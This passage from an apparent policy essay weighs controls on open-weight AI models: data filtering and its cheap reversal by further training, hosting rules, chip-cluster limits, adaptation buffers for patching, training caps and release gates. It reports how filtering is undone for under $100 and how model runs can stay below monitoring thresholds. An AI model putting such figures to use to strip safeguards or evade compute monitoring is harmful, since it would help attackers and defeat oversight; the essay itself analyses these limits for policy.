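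In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied specialised biology models, which developers often publish. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks that involve viruses. Further training on the removed data restored the lost performance for at most about $80. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had suitable data.

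| Study | Largest model | What the researchers removed | Size of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Text on dangerous biology | Up to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | 1.4–2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medical text, with added suppression | About 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations |

The three attacks had different goals, so the table doesn't rank the methods. All three took few resources. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that much of the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* may disappear after changes to the model that also take few resources.

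Filtering is still worthwhile because it requires few resources and hinders people who download a model and only ask it questions. It hinders a capable group that has the missing data much less, so a release gate must also include tests of filtered models after further training. Filtering may also work less well for hacking than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works better on precise facts than on general tendencies, and hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which developers want models to keep.

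Maiwald and colleagues describe another method, which concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small group of parameters during training. The developer can delete those parameters before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its servers for vetted users. This would combine well with staged access if the published version proved hard enough to retrain.

### What remains possible after publication

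Deleting a model from one website doesn't delete the copies elsewhere. After the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, people discovered that it could produce images of child sexual abuse. The model was eventually removed from its original site but still circulates widely, according to Transformer. A model's size does little to prevent copying. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte download fits on a single two-terabyte drive and takes about three and a half hours to send over a gigabit connection. Even if a government removes a file from every site it controls, a user can download the file from a site abroad and upload it again under another name.

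Rules for hosting companies can do more, since many people use open models through a service instead of running them on their own hardware. Hall, citing Mozilla, reports that seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese open-weight models in August 2026. Governments could require hosts to check who their customers are, add the filters that the downloaded models lack, and close attackers' accounts. Moonshot could also include these safeguards in the contracts that K3's licence requires resellers to sign.

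A company that only rents out chips may not see which model a customer runs, but it can still verify the customer's identity and notice when someone rents an unusually large cluster.

How much such controls achieve depends on the size of the model. Holding K3 in memory takes 20 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. MIRI's draft treaty would put any cluster with more than the computing power of 16 H100s in a monitored building. Twenty H100s would exceed that limit, but 12 of Nvidia's H200s, which are about as fast and have 141 gigabytes each, could hold K3 and stay under it. GLM-5.2, compressed to 372 gigabytes, fits on five H100s. Controls on large clusters can therefore limit how many copies an attacker runs at once and how far anyone can extend the biggest models, but they can't stop a small group from running one copy.

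The remaining option is to repair the systems the model can attack. Government testers can examine a new model within days, as they did with K3, and warn the operators of vulnerable systems. The operators can then install patches, disconnect old equipment from the internet and use the same model to search for weaknesses. They will get much more done if they start before the weights are published.

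### Four months or twelve

An *adaptation buffer* is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. In her essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues for using this time to build defences rather than trying to stop the capability from ever spreading. Once a leading developer has shown that something is possible, others usually learn to do it more cheaply, and permanently keeping it from them would require ever more intrusive controls.

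Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling every developer gets harder as more of them become able to build a dangerous model. They concluded that society also needs ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage.

Suppose a closed model learns to find serious flaws in software that 10,000 hospitals use. The software's makers get access to the model at once. They need a month to find the flaws and another to write and test the repairs. Each month after that, a quarter of the hospitals that are still vulnerable install the repairs. An open-weight model with the same skill appears after either four or twelve months.

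| Share of remaining hospitals that install repairs each month | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 5,625 | 563 |
| Half | 2,500 | 10 |

If the makers have four months, they can finish the repairs, but more than half the hospitals will still be open to attack when the model comes out. They could spend the time on the most important hospitals and disconnect some of the others. With twelve months, most hospitals are safe, and the makers can replace some equipment that can't be repaired. Faster installation also helps a lot. If the makers had to wait a month for access to the closed model and installation went at the slower rate, 7,500 hospitals would still be vulnerable after four months.

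Epoch AI measured a general lag of roughly four months in May 2026, so the shorter buffer is the realistic one unless something lengthens it. A release gate could lengthen it by delaying the weights. Vetted defenders could also get the closed model before the public does. A pause by members doesn't lengthen the buffer for a capability they already have, because outsiders keep working towards it. But it does postpone the next capability, so defenders don't have to deal with both at once.

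Twelve months would achieve less against a new virus, which Amodei expects to take years to defend against. Governments could still buy more protective equipment and press companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders more carefully.

Scher and colleagues think that defence will fail in at least one case. They say some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour the attacker permanently. In other areas, such as computer security, defenders might eventually win, but attackers may have strong models before defenders have hardened everything. The hospital example supports their point about timing, since 563 hospitals remain open to attack even after a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad each attack would be. If a single failure could kill millions, a buffer is not enough and publication has to be prevented.

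### What does a training cap mean when strong models are public?

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but anyone can already download some models that exceeded that limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. If the draft came into force tomorrow, it would forbid developers to train new models on that scale, but R1 would remain on thousands of computers.

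The cap would still stop anyone from going much further, but it would weaken over time, partly because algorithms would improve. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed to a third each year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could match R1 after about 15 months, and a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could match it after about five and a half years. A single invention can shorten these times considerably. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing power as two years of ordinary progress.

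The other weakness is that a developer can start from published weights. An unmonitored run of just under 10²² operations is more than 750 times the size of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. It would add 0.25 per cent to the computing power used for R1, but that can be enough to distil a stronger model's answers. For GLM-5.2, distillation would stay below the monitoring threshold if the model uses less than half its parameters for each token.

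People can also get more from a published model without training it further, by letting it reason for longer or running many copies together. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone has already trained a model that can cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments must control running models as well as training them. They admit that this would be more invasive, and argue for stopping before such a model exists. Once such a model's weights were public, the 16-chip limit would matter more than the limit on training, and the memory figures for K3 and GLM-5.2 suggest that a 16-chip limit would be too high.

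The training cap is therefore best measured from the strongest published model. If that model is harmless, the cap keeps a safe distance between what anyone can download and what would be dangerous. Each stronger release shortens that distance, even if nobody breaks the cap. A treaty that limits training but not releases therefore protects less each time a developer publishes a stronger model trained before the treaty took effect.

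### Would gates entrench a few companies?

A large company can pay for months of testing more easily than a start-up or a university can, so requiring such testing before release could add to the concentration that Zuckerberg warned of. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised the same worry with Hall. He also doubted that restrictions on American developers would keep capable models from attackers once similar ones were freely available elsewhere.

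Supporters of gates can answer much of the first objection by limiting the gates to models at the frontier of a named dangerous capability. If a regime named hacking, for example, every developer would run a short, cheap test on a copy of its model without safeguards. A developer could publish a model that was no better at hacking than the strongest model already public. Only stronger models would face the full set of tests. Very few of the 857 releases that SemiAnalysis counted could have been the strongest open model for hacking at the time, so nearly all would have passed the short test.

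The gate must measure the danger itself, because general ability is a poor guide to it, as K3's hacking results showed. For a decision about publication, K3 should be compared with GLM-5.2 rather than with the best closed models, because that comparison shows what attackers would gain. K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so it would have needed the full tests. It would have looked weak next to the best closed models and passed without them.

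Even a narrow gate leaves some concentration, because a company whose model fails can keep selling access to it, while a company that depends on publishing weights loses its business. Publicly funded testers would help smaller developers and keep large companies from judging their competitors. The regime could remove the gate for a particular capability once defenders had repaired enough systems. That would be feasible for many software flaws, but the gate might have to stay indefinitely for a capability that helps someone build a biological weapon.

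Stoica's other objection is harder to answer, because a gate in the United States and Europe doesn't stop developers from publishing weights from a country without one. China's draft export rule is the only sign so far that it might adopt something similar.
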